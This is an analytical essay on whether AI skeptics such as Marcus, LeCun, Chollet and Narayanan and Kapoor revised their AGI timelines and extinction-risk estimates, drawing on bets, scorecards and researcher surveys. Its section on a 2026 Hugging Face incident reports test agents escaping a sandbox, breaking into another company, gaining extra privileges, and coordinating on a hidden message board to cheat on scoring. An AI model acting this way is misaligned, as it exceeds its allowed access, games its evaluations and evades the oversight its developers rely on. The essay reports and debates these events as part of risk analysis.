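5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert. Joining up existing libraries doesn't count.
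7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement.
10. Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that software can verify.

Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on robotics. Ten separate systems for the ten tasks would not count, though some tailoring is allowed. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs to be about 91% confident to break even. Both promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the bet only decides who picks the charities.

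The two men agreed in the bet that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, so neither can now say that the tasks were irrelevant. They also agreed to let a panel of judges decide, but the judges have a lot of discretion and will need it to decide what counts as an Oscar-calibre screenplay. The mathematical task became more precise after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. An AI system now has to convert the proofs in 20 out of 20 papers from different fields into formal mathematics, and the proofs may rely only on results that are in, or close to, existing formal libraries.

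The threshold makes the bet hard for Brundage because even if AI could do every other task, he would still need it to produce a great book, screenplay or discovery. Suppose AI has a 90% chance at each of the other seven tasks and a 20% chance at each of these three, and the outcomes are independent. Brundage would then win only about 27% of the time. Marcus could therefore win even if AI does most of the tasks. Forecasters seem to have reasoned similarly. In January 2025, those answering the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. Metaculus forecasters also put the chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030 at 96%.

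Soon after the bet, Marcus also made a tighter forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025 (Marcus, in *Review of past predictions*). He later counted it as correct, and wrote that perhaps no system had done any. In September 2026 he said that, as far as he knew, this was still true. But the bet is about what is technically feasible, so an AI system can pass a task that nobody has tried, as long as it could do so with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The lack of a known success is therefore weaker evidence for Marcus than it sounds.

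His remark also came before the mathematical results of the autumn. The bet's judges are not known to have ruled on any of them. Astra's translation of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into Lean looks relevant to the task on proofs, but Hansen's team found that the Lean code does not match the paper, which is the kind of failure the task should expose. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be a big enough discovery to count, but Alpöge steered Claude for six weeks, which is more human involvement than the bet allows. For the task on video games, ARC-AGI-3 covers only small, simple games. Marcus has a good chance of winning, though more because the bet requires eight tasks than because AI is far from doing any of them.

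### AI as normal technology

In June 2024, before o1, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI scaling myths*, an essay subtitled "Scaling will run out. The question is when." It is listed on the site of their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, which they formerly called *AI Snake Oil* and used to criticise dubious AI products.

The new name comes from an April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use the phrase to describe today's AI, to predict what AI will be in the foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. A normal technology can still be a major one, since they count electricity and the internet as examples. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

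Their argument depends on separating stages that people often run together. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, gives an example of each:

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Researchers make something newly possible | LLMs |
| Products and applications | Developers build a usable tool around it | An AI code editor |
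| Early adoption | People start using the tool | Individuals make simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | People and organisations change how they work | Extreme personalisation |

Each stage takes its own time, so a sudden improvement in models does not necessarily speed up the later ones. Suppose an AI model learns to draft contracts as well as a lawyer. A software company still has to make it safe for confidential documents, law firms have to decide who checks its work, and clients who pay by the hour have to negotiate new prices. In February 2026, Justin Curl and Kapoor applied the framework to the legal profession in an essay called *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*. The same month, according to the newsletter's AI as Normal Technology page, Kapoor and Narayanan announced a paper that measures the gap between what agents can do and how reliably they do it. That gap is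 one reason a good model may not become a good product.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have no AGI date to revise, because they don't think AGI marks a turning point. In May 2025 they called it "seductive but misguided" to treat AGI as a milestone on the way to transformative AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Arvind Narayanan* page.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed what they emphasise. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they wrote that the core of their thesis is its account of how AI affects society, not any specific impact. They called this a "very weak claim" and said that many readers find it almost tautological. They still rejected a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves itself very quickly. The clarification makes the thesis easier to accept but harder to refute. The April essay contained a prediction about the foreseeable future,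 but if the core is only that capability, products and adoption are different things, almost no event could contradict it.

Their 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* makes a riskier claim. In a passage that Willison quotes, they argue that there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it passes some threshold of ability. Software is a hard case for their argument because it has few regulatory barriers and coding agents are among the most capable AI products. If layoffs don't happen there, most other professions should be safer still. The argument would fail if companies dismissed large numbers of programmers after agents improved further, and evidence from before that improvement can't rule this out.

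Fast-growing sales of AI do not settle the matter either, because a company that has adopted coding agents may not yet have reorganised its work. Demirer and his colleagues found that AI increased coding activity far more than software releases, as one would expect under the framework. Growing revenue does count against any claim that adoption itself must be slow, and programmers took up agents within months once the agents worked well. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be harder to defend if companies began to release several times as much software with the same staff.

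Some critics accept Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's forecast of gradual change but object to calling AI a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens wrote in 2026 that the two are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. A copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that they conclude from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies. This criticism is fair, because how fast a technology spreads is weak evidence of what it will eventually be able to do. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan himself expects AI to automate a broad range of tasks and a growing share of whole occupations, which few people would call normal even if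 it took fifty years.

Andrew Ng seems to hold a similar combination of views. He has encouraged developers to build agents while describing AGI as a long way off. No dated forecast of his from 2026 has been found, so it is unknown whether the newer agents have changed his estimate.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, separates the stages in much the same way. He estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software typically needs another 20 years or more to spread widely, and that a technology reshapes the economy only after more than 50 years of large-scale use. Hype moves much faster than any of these. His example for software is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began in 1969. Linux, a free version, followed in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012.

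A reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter. Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. The history he describes is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show whether the pace has changed. Coding agents can do some of the work of installing themselves and adapting to a customer's business, which earlier software could not do.

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He leaves the original wording and dates unchanged. The table gives some of these predictions, with his verdicts from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and a July review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

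| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Correct: LLMs, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use by 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, decided early |
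| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, decided early |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

The scorecard lets readers see when Brooks is generous to himself. He counts LLMs as something beyond deep learning, which is doubtful because, as he explains in the same post, they are a form of it. He also labels some cases "hemming and hawing", meaning that an event seems to have happened earlier than he predicted but, in his view, isn't what people had promised. He applies this label to Waymo's taxis because people can give the cars instructions remotely. That may be justified, but it is the kind of reinterpretation that putting dates on predictions should prevent. In July, however, he agreed to count Waymo's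 service towards the 50 cities. He still expected to be right, because Waymo had been in five cities in 2025 and was aiming for ten in 2026.

A bigger weakness is that many of the predictions are of the form "no earlier than" a given date, so they fail only if something happens too soon. Brooks marked his forecast about robots for the elderly as correct while admitting that he had been "way too optimistic", since he now thinks they will arrive much later than 2028. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have an even better record. The scorecard shows that Brooks was right to resist the enthusiasm of 2018, but it is much weaker evidence that he can predict when things will happen.

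Brooks accepts that coding assistants have made "real progress" in a narrow field. He attributes the usefulness of LLMs mainly to the mechanisms that control them, and doesn't think more training necessarily improves them. Marcus holds a similar view, but the two are not entirely independent, since they founded Robust.AI together in 2019, according to YesPress' *Gary Marcus*. One of Brooks's five new predictions, which run until 1 January 2036, is that companies will compete over such mechanisms. He has not said how he will measure that.

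## Did the skeptics' own estimates of catastrophic risk change?

Marcus is the only skeptic in this history known to have raised a numerical estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. He raised it in July 2025 because of Elon Musk's power and Musk's company's weak control of its chatbot, not because models had become more capable. Chollet brought his AGI forecast forward by about four years and has made no known statement about catastrophic risk since. LeCun dismissed the danger before reasoning models appeared and still does. Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to estimate the probability.

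| Person | View of AI's abilities | Risk view before September 2024 | Latest risk view | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | LLMs are useful for code and mathematics but won't lead to human-level AI | A sudden AI takeover is "preposterous" | Not worried "at all" about extinction (October 2026) | No change; he blames recent incidents on poor design and oversight |
| Gary Marcus | Recent models are real advances but not AGI | No figure established; he later said he had always found many extinction scenarios contrived | "Maybe 3%" (July 2025); rejects extinction by 2030 (September 2026) | Musk's power and weak control of Grok |
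| François Chollet | AGI in the early 2030s, where he once expected the mid-2030s | No estimate found; a 2017 essay rejects an intelligence explosion | No statement found | None |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | AI will change the economy gradually | Decline to give a number (2024) | Still decline (2026) | No valid method exists for such estimates |
| Karpathy, Dettmers, Kambhampati, Mitchell, Sutton, Ng and Brooks | Various | Not established | Not established | Not established |

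The people in the last row may well have spoken about the risk, so the table gives no evidence of whether their views changed.

### What the numbers refer to

Risk estimates became front-page news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by about 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%.

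Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists other well-known estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

Amodei's figure is the highest of these, but he may not be the most worried about extinction, because things could go really badly without everybody dying. The period an estimate covers also matters. A summary at the top of the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the researchers' estimate as more than 10% "this decade", which ends around 2030, but Hubinger had written "within the next decade", which ends around 2036.

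### LeCun in 2024 and 2026

In October 2024, a month after OpenAI released o1, the Wall Street Journal asked LeCun whether people should fear that AI would soon become powerful enough to be a hazard. He called the idea "complete B.S."

Two years later he told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the headline of that Fortune interview, his phrase "zero concerns" refers to human extinction, but in the article he was talking about a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. He thinks companies could have prevented all of them. The two views are consistent, but someone could easily hold one without the other.

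LeCun's unchanged view of the danger doesn't show how a person responds to a shorter AGI forecast, because his own forecast never became shorter. He accepted that LLMs had become good at code and mathematics, but this didn't visibly change his view of the danger. At Brown in April 2026, he acknowledged a smaller danger, from agents that can't predict the results of their actions, but he evidently regards this as an engineering problem.

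Much of what he told Forlini was about the people who give warnings. He said many people who work on AI safety "have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members have long worried about AI. He called Amodei "deluded" and said that telling the public AI could kill everyone was terrible marketing. These remarks might explain why some employees of AI companies give high estimates, but they are not evidence that the estimates are too high.

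### Why Marcus went from "vanishingly unlikely" to 3%

In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* (July 2025), Marcus put the chance of human extinction through AI at "maybe 3%". In May he had told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that the chance was low. He wrote in July that extinction had seemed "vanishingly unlikely" to him in May, though some kind of catastrophe had seemed likely.

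Marcus had several reasons for his earlier view. He thought it would be hard to kill everyone because people live all over the planet, differ genetically and are very resourceful. He also thought an AI system was unlikely to be malicious any time soon. He worried more about people misusing AI, for example to make biological weapons at home, but expected others to stop such an attack long before it could cause extinction.

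The size of the increase is unclear because he never put a number on "vanishingly unlikely". His estimate rose thirtyfold if he meant 0.1%, and tripled if he meant 1%. He said only that 3% was much higher than his estimate a month earlier and still lower than most people's in the industry.

Marcus changed his mind over a few days in July. On the 9th, Musk's company xAI introduced its chatbot Grok 4. Musk said at the launch that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it. Around the same time, Grok was producing antisemitic and sexually violent text, and xAI failed to stop it for days. The company traced one set of offensive posts to a few small changes to the system. Marcus inferred that xAI controlled Grok's behaviour mostly by trial and error. He also thought the company had skipped the usual pre-release safety tests or done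 them badly.

Marcus then listed eleven things that might together "really screw up the planet". Nine describe a person with worldwide influence, devoted followers, leverage over governments, a taste for risk, and either malice or reckless indifference towards humanity. He wrote that Musk fitted the description. The other two are that an AI system, which Marcus specified was "not necessarily very smart", has a great deal of power over the world and that its owner has poor control of it.

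Marcus wrote that Grok was a long way from AGI and hardly smart enough to plan world domination. Musk hoped to build billions of robots, but Marcus gave him almost no chance of having even one billion by 2030. So Marcus didn't raise his risk estimate to 3% in response to more capable models, though it could easily look that way in a chart of estimates over time because the increase came ten months after o1.

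Capability still matters indirectly to his argument, because governments and companies give power to AI systems they think are useful. Marcus mentioned a report, published the day he wrote, that the US Defense Department had begun using Grok. A chatbot that nobody found useful would probably not get that kind of access.

In March 2026, Marcus argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that exaggerated predictions had persuaded governments to use unreliable AI in war. He thought this could accidentally escalate a war and cause thousands or even millions of unnecessary deaths. The danger he described comes from AI being too weak, so if he is right, a more reliable model would reduce it. But a more reliable model could also be more useful to someone who wanted to do harm, and such misuse was his main worry before 2025.

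Marcus came closest to linking risk with capability in his September 2026 post on GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that without knowing more about how Astra worked, he felt less confident about what it could do and "what new risks we may encounter". He thought Astra seemed less monitorable than earlier systems, meaning that its bad behaviour is harder to detect, and said that nobody should want this in a more capable model. He also thought it seemed easier to align. He gave no new probability, and his uncertainty about the risks doesn't show that he thought they had grown.

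### Chollet's essay against an intelligence explosion

Chollet's best-known statement on the subject is a 2017 essay in which he argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion, where each AI system designs a better successor until people are left far behind.

Chollet objected that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain or a program, so a system can't make itself vastly more intelligent just by rewriting its own code. He also pointed to science as a system that already improves its own tools. The number of scientists and the money they spend had grown exponentially, but he judged that progress had been roughly steady, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

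His shorter AGI forecast doesn't contradict the essay, because he could expect AGI around 2030 and still expect it to improve slowly after that. ARC Prize's interest in testing for recursive self-improvement doesn't show that he has changed his mind either, since an organisation might want such a test whether or not it expected an intelligence explosion.

Chollet's essay rejects one route to catastrophe, in which a self-improving system overtakes everyone before they can react, but it does not estimate catastrophic risk. People could still use AI to make a biological weapon, or gradually hand over so many decisions to it that they could no longer take them back. Even if Chollet still agrees with all of the essay, his view of these dangers is unknown.

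### Refusing to give a number

In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an essay that nobody had a sound basis for estimating the probability that AI would cause human extinction. They republished it in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* and wrote in a new preface that estimates had not become more rigorous. They didn't think forecasters intended to mislead anyone, but they said the numbers gave vague fears "a facade of quantification".

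They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a number to someone who doubts it:

- **Past cases.** A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Extinction through AI has no similar cases. Forecasters have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.
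- **A reliable theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact partly from physics. No comparable theory exists for AI.
- **Personal judgement.** A forecaster can simply give the number that seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people tend to trust such a number more than they should, because most probabilities they come across have a tested method behind them.

They object mainly to governments basing policy on such estimates. If a state restricts the release of AI models because of a 10% risk, it burdens people who may reasonably reject the figure, so it owes them an explanation. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel of experts who make forecasts about AI.

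This argument counts against low estimates as well as high ones. Past cases support neither Marcus's 3% nor LeCun's complete lack of worry. A government that refuses to use numbers still has to judge the risk, because doing nothing treats it as small or impossible to reduce. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a government should act on reasons that don't depend on a figure, and they accept that past disasters can teach useful lessons.

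Josh Marshall made a similar complaint in September 2026 in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*. He called the estimates that AI researchers were exchanging "bullshitting and spitballing", because nobody had a framework for producing them. But he thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the warnings as just another attempt to scare people.

### The Hugging Face incident

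In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products and ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no intended internet connection. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that the agents got out and entered Hugging Face's systems through a previously unknown security flaw. OpenAI's staff had not directed this and didn't know about it for several days.

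METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, then examined some of OpenAI's records over six days. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, they found that about 1,200 agents had used a hidden message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them from communicating. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Some had received impossible tasks and used the board to look for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they had been trying to find out how the test was scored more than to steal the answers.

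CBS News describes a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents gave themselves extra privileges in software the company ran and attacked its internal networks. METR and Redwood did not assess this incident because it fell outside the period their records covered. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had reached outside networks during tests, apparently on a smaller scale.

LeCun blamed the companies. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. He called the sandboxes leaky and "horribly designed" and said that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity.

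Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that the incident was clear evidence that "the world currently doesn't know how to build these systems safely". Perrigo describes the incident as the kind of "warning shot" that safety advocates had long expected.

LeCun's first claim is true only in a narrow sense. OpenAI had asked the agents to do well on a test, but nobody had asked them to attack another company. Worries about losing control of AI have long included cases like this, where people set the goal and the system finds a harmful way to reach it. That can happen without the agent having a goal of its own, so LeCun's description of the incident is compatible with Hobbhahn's.

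His claim about the sandboxes has better support. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a *New York Times* report that two employees had told top executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. If the report is accurate, OpenAI had a chance to prevent the incident. But "totally preventable" is limited comfort, because a company with every reason to avoid such an attack let the tests continue after being warned, and a competitor under the same pressure might do so too.

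Poor security can't be the whole explanation, either. A chatbot from 2023 would have stayed inside the same insecure sandbox because it couldn't have found the way out. As agents improve, a sandbox becomes less safe even if nobody changes it. LeCun evidently believes developers can build sandboxes that will hold much more capable agents, while Hobbhahn thinks nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe.

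The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents broke into computers while trying to do well on a test, and Hugging Face's security team detected them. Someone who already thought AI might escape human control has reason to take that possibility more seriously, but the attack doesn't show how an escaped system could kill everyone.

### Marcus on the incident

Marcus was more worried than LeCun. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he wrote in July that the attack should be a wake-up call. He took some comfort that the system had not set itself a goal and "was just trying to cheat on a test". It had also run without its usual safeguards, so the test showed how bad things could get, not what an ordinary user would see. But he expected people to find ways around those safeguards, and he predicted more similar incidents. He recommended that the industry slow down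 or pause, and thought it would do so only if companies were legally liable for the harm they cause.

By late August Marcus was objecting to how others described the agents. Dwarkesh Patel had written a widely read account in which the agents formed secret civilisations, became giddy with excitement and died trying to reach their goals. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprints a reply by Anil Seth, who studies consciousness. Seth wrote that agents are programs, which don't feel, want or die, and that treating them as living beings distracts from the lax testing that allowed the attack.

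That criticism of Patel's language is fair, but it says little about how dangerous the agents are. A computer virus can shut down a hospital without having any desires. Seth himself accepted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and called for much better testing and isolation.

Marcus sounded closest to LeCun on 29 September, when he wrote that the "so-called rogue agents" do what their developers program them to do. He said that OpenAI should replace its management. Both men therefore blame people at the company, but LeCun is not concerned about such incidents, while Marcus thinks the industry should slow down.

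Neither of them announced a higher risk estimate because of the incident, and no other capability skeptic is known to have done so.

### The questions Marcus asked in September 2026

Coxon's resignation prompted Marcus to write about extinction again. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, published on 10 September, Marcus (2026) told readers they didn't need to worry about AI wiping out humanity by 2030. He accepted that Coxon was in a position to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed, but doubted that they knew much about the world beyond their technical work.

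He asked why machines would try to take over, since he sees no sign that they are trying or soon will, and why people couldn't unplug them. His main question was how an AI system with a motive and superhuman intelligence would kill every person on Earth. He wrote that he had never seen anyone from that camp answer it with any sophistication. He thought the best attempt was Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he found its account of how extinction would happen weak and unconvincing. He added that people who predict a war between humans and machines seem to know nothing about how wars work.

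Hinton partly answered Marcus in a BBC interview that week. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he said that AI could design dangerous viruses, carry out devastating cyberattacks and cause chaos just by talking to people, and that there were countless other ways. These methods could plausibly kill a great many people, but Marcus had asked about killing everyone, and Hinton didn't explain how any of them would reach the last survivors.

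People who fear extinction can reply that they don't need to know how it would happen. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. The comparison works only if the AI system is that much stronger and is trying to win, and Marcus disputes both for the near future. He still expects superintelligence eventually, so his argument is mostly about timing.

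Marcus's questions also apply only to extinction. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would not need to reach everyone, and in May 2025 he had thought that some kind of catastrophe was likely. The essay also does not contradict his 3% estimate, because he gave no period for that figure and was now writing about 2030.

He also accused the people he calls doomers of making things worse, arguing that each warning that AI will kill everyone persuades investors that the technology is powerful, which has made OpenAI and Anthropic richer. The warnings could have this effect even if they are right.

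Talking Points Memo quotes another comment Marcus made about Coxon the same week. Marcus disagreed with Coxon about timing and thought he was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but called his account "disconcerting (and plausible)". Marshall took this to mean that Marcus thought the danger itself was plausible, but the quoted sentence is about Coxon's description of the "dangerous thought processes" inside the two companies.

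### Estimates that rose with capability

Unlike the skeptics, Hinton and Bengio changed their views on both the timing and the danger of advanced AI in 2023. Hinton told the *New York Times* that May that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He left Google and began to warn about the danger. Bengio later said that researchers had expected such AI in "decades or centuries", but that it might come in a few years, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). In 2023 he signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both men think a system much smarter than people could pursue goals that conflict with ours, so for them an earlier arrival leaves less time to find a solution. Reasoning models gave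 Bengio another reason to worry. In October 2025, in Hindustan Times' *A ‘Godfather of AI’ Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction*, he partly attributed AI's tendency to deceive to these models "getting good at strategizing". In September 2026 Hinton agreed that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

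The clearest recent example of a similar change comes from the economist Noah Smith, who told Shapira in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* that he had raised his estimate about tenfold, partly because of the arrival of AI agents. His main scenario was a disaster much worse than COVID-19. A tenfold increase can still leave a low estimate, since ten times 0.1% is only 1%. Smith is not a machine learning practitioner, so his case doesn't show that any of the skeptics in this history responded to better models in the same way.

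Smith also argued that incidents of rogue AI lower the risk of doom. An early, limited failure could, for example, frighten governments and companies into taking precautions before a worse one. The Hugging Face attack could then be evidence that OpenAI controls its agents poorly and still make a later catastrophe less likely. None of the skeptics is known to have lowered an estimate for this reason, and LeCun's was already near zero.

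## Should a shorter AGI forecast raise a risk estimate, and does it do so in surveys?

A shorter AGI forecast should raise a person's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next decade or so. It should raise their estimate for the whole century much less, unless they had doubted that AGI would arrive by 2100 or think an early AGI would be more dangerous than a late one. Surveys roughly fit this pattern. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median forecast for human-level machines moved more than ten years earlier, while their median risk estimate did not rise. But when a panel of experts considered slow and rapid progress in 2026, their median estimate of the risk by 2100 was five times higher for rapid progress than for slow progress.

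### Two factors

The risk of an AI catastrophe by a given date is roughly the product of two probabilities:

risk by a date ≈ chance of AGI by that date × chance of catastrophe by that date if AGI has arrived

A new AGI forecast changes the first factor but not necessarily the second. The table applies the formula to two invented people who each shorten their AGI forecast.

| Person | Chance of catastrophe given AGI | Period | Chance of AGI, before and after | Risk, before and after |
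|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | By 2035 | 10%, then 50% | 0.1%, then 0.5% |
| A | 1% | By 2100 | 90%, then 95% | 0.9%, then 0.95% |
| B | 10% | By 2100 | 5%, then 60% | 0.5%, then 6% |

Person A's risk by 2035 grows fivefold, but A's risk by 2100 hardly changes because A already expected AGI this century. If someone starts at 90%, their probability of AGI can rise by at most a ninth, to 100%. Person B had thought AGI very unlikely this century, so B's risk becomes 12 times as large.

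Chollet, whose AGI forecast moved from the mid-2030s to the early 2030s, resembles A. LeCun also resembles A in expecting human-level AI eventually, though from a different kind of system. Dettmers is closer to B because he thinks AGI will not happen. If he came to expect it, he would have to raise his risk estimate a lot, unless he also thought AGI would be almost harmless. For someone who is sure that developers can control AGI, the second factor is close to zero, so a change of date has little effect on the risk estimate.

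The formula leaves out catastrophes caused by AI that falls short of AGI. Marcus raised his estimate in 2025 because he worried about this kind of catastrophe, in which a weak system has too much power and a reckless owner.

### Would an early AGI be more dangerous?

Researchers need time to work out how to control very capable systems, and governments need time to write and enforce rules. If AGI arrives in 2032 instead of 2050, both will have made less progress. If Person A therefore doubles the second factor from 1% to 2%, A's estimate of the risk by 2100 rises from 0.9% to 1.9%, and nearly all of the increase comes from the second factor.

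One reply is that an AGI built soon would probably resemble today's reasoning models, which researchers can already study. An AGI built in 2050 might work on principles nobody has examined, and much of the earlier safety research would then no longer apply. If A lowers the second factor to 0.8% for this reason, the risk by 2035 still rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, but the risk by 2100 falls from 0.9% to 0.76%.

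This reply depends on people learning enough from current systems and acting on what they learn. Kambhampati's group doubts that a chain of thought shows how a model reached its answer. If they are right, reading these chains, a popular way of studying the systems, is less useful. OpenAI could study the agents that broke into Hugging Face as closely as it liked, and it still failed to contain them. But extra time, too, reduces the risk only if researchers and governments use it.

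An earlier AGI also leaves more years for something to go wrong before a fixed date. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% in every year after AGI arrives. The chance of a catastrophe before 2100 is then about 2% if AGI arrives in 2080 and about 6% if it arrives in 2035. This effect nearly disappears if most of the danger comes in the first few years after AGI.

### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

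AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the third survey, whose questions were nearly identical to those in the second. Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives its main results.

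The last column of the table shows respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for high-level machine intelligence | 50% date for full automation of all occupations | Median risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 5% or more |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
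| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The median forecast date for machine intelligence changed most between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but the median risk estimate did not rise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts' paper on the 2023 survey, reports that a majority gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a comparable loss of power, as a majority had in 2022. The median risk estimate then doubled between 2023 and 2024, although the forecast date moved by only five years. If shorter AGI forecasts were the main reason for higher risk estimates, the estimate should have risen more between 2022 and 2023 than in the following year.

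The two-factor formula helps explain this. Portfolio reports the general risk question without a deadline, so a researcher who already expected machine intelligence to arrive eventually would have little reason to change their answer when the forecast moved from 2047 to 2042. If the increase in 2024 reflects a real change in opinion, either researchers became more worried about what advanced AI would do, or fewer of them doubted that it would ever arrive.

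The increase may also be smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Suppose that 49 of 100 researchers put the risk at 10% and the other 51 put it at 5%. The median is 5%. If two people move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, although the other 98 haven't changed their answers. In the real surveys, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% risk in 2023, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question. In 2024 it was 51% across three versions of the question, so the share may have grown by 13 percentage points or hardly at all.

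The mean in 2024 was 18.3%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high estimates. About a quarter of respondents put the risk at 25% or more.

The December 2024 responses came too early to show most of the effect of reasoning models. OpenAI had released o1 three months before and announced o3 only on 20 December. None of the respondents had used the coding agents that changed Karpathy's mind a year later.

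The sample has other limits. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading journals or conferences in 2023, and about 10% replied. People worried about AI may be more or less willing than others to answer such a survey. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less.

Forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, the 50% date was 2042 for machines that can do every task and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Different definitions may account for part of the 56-year gap, but AI Impacts' researchers do not know why it is so large. In the two-factor formula, the earlier date gives a much higher risk by 2050 than the later one.

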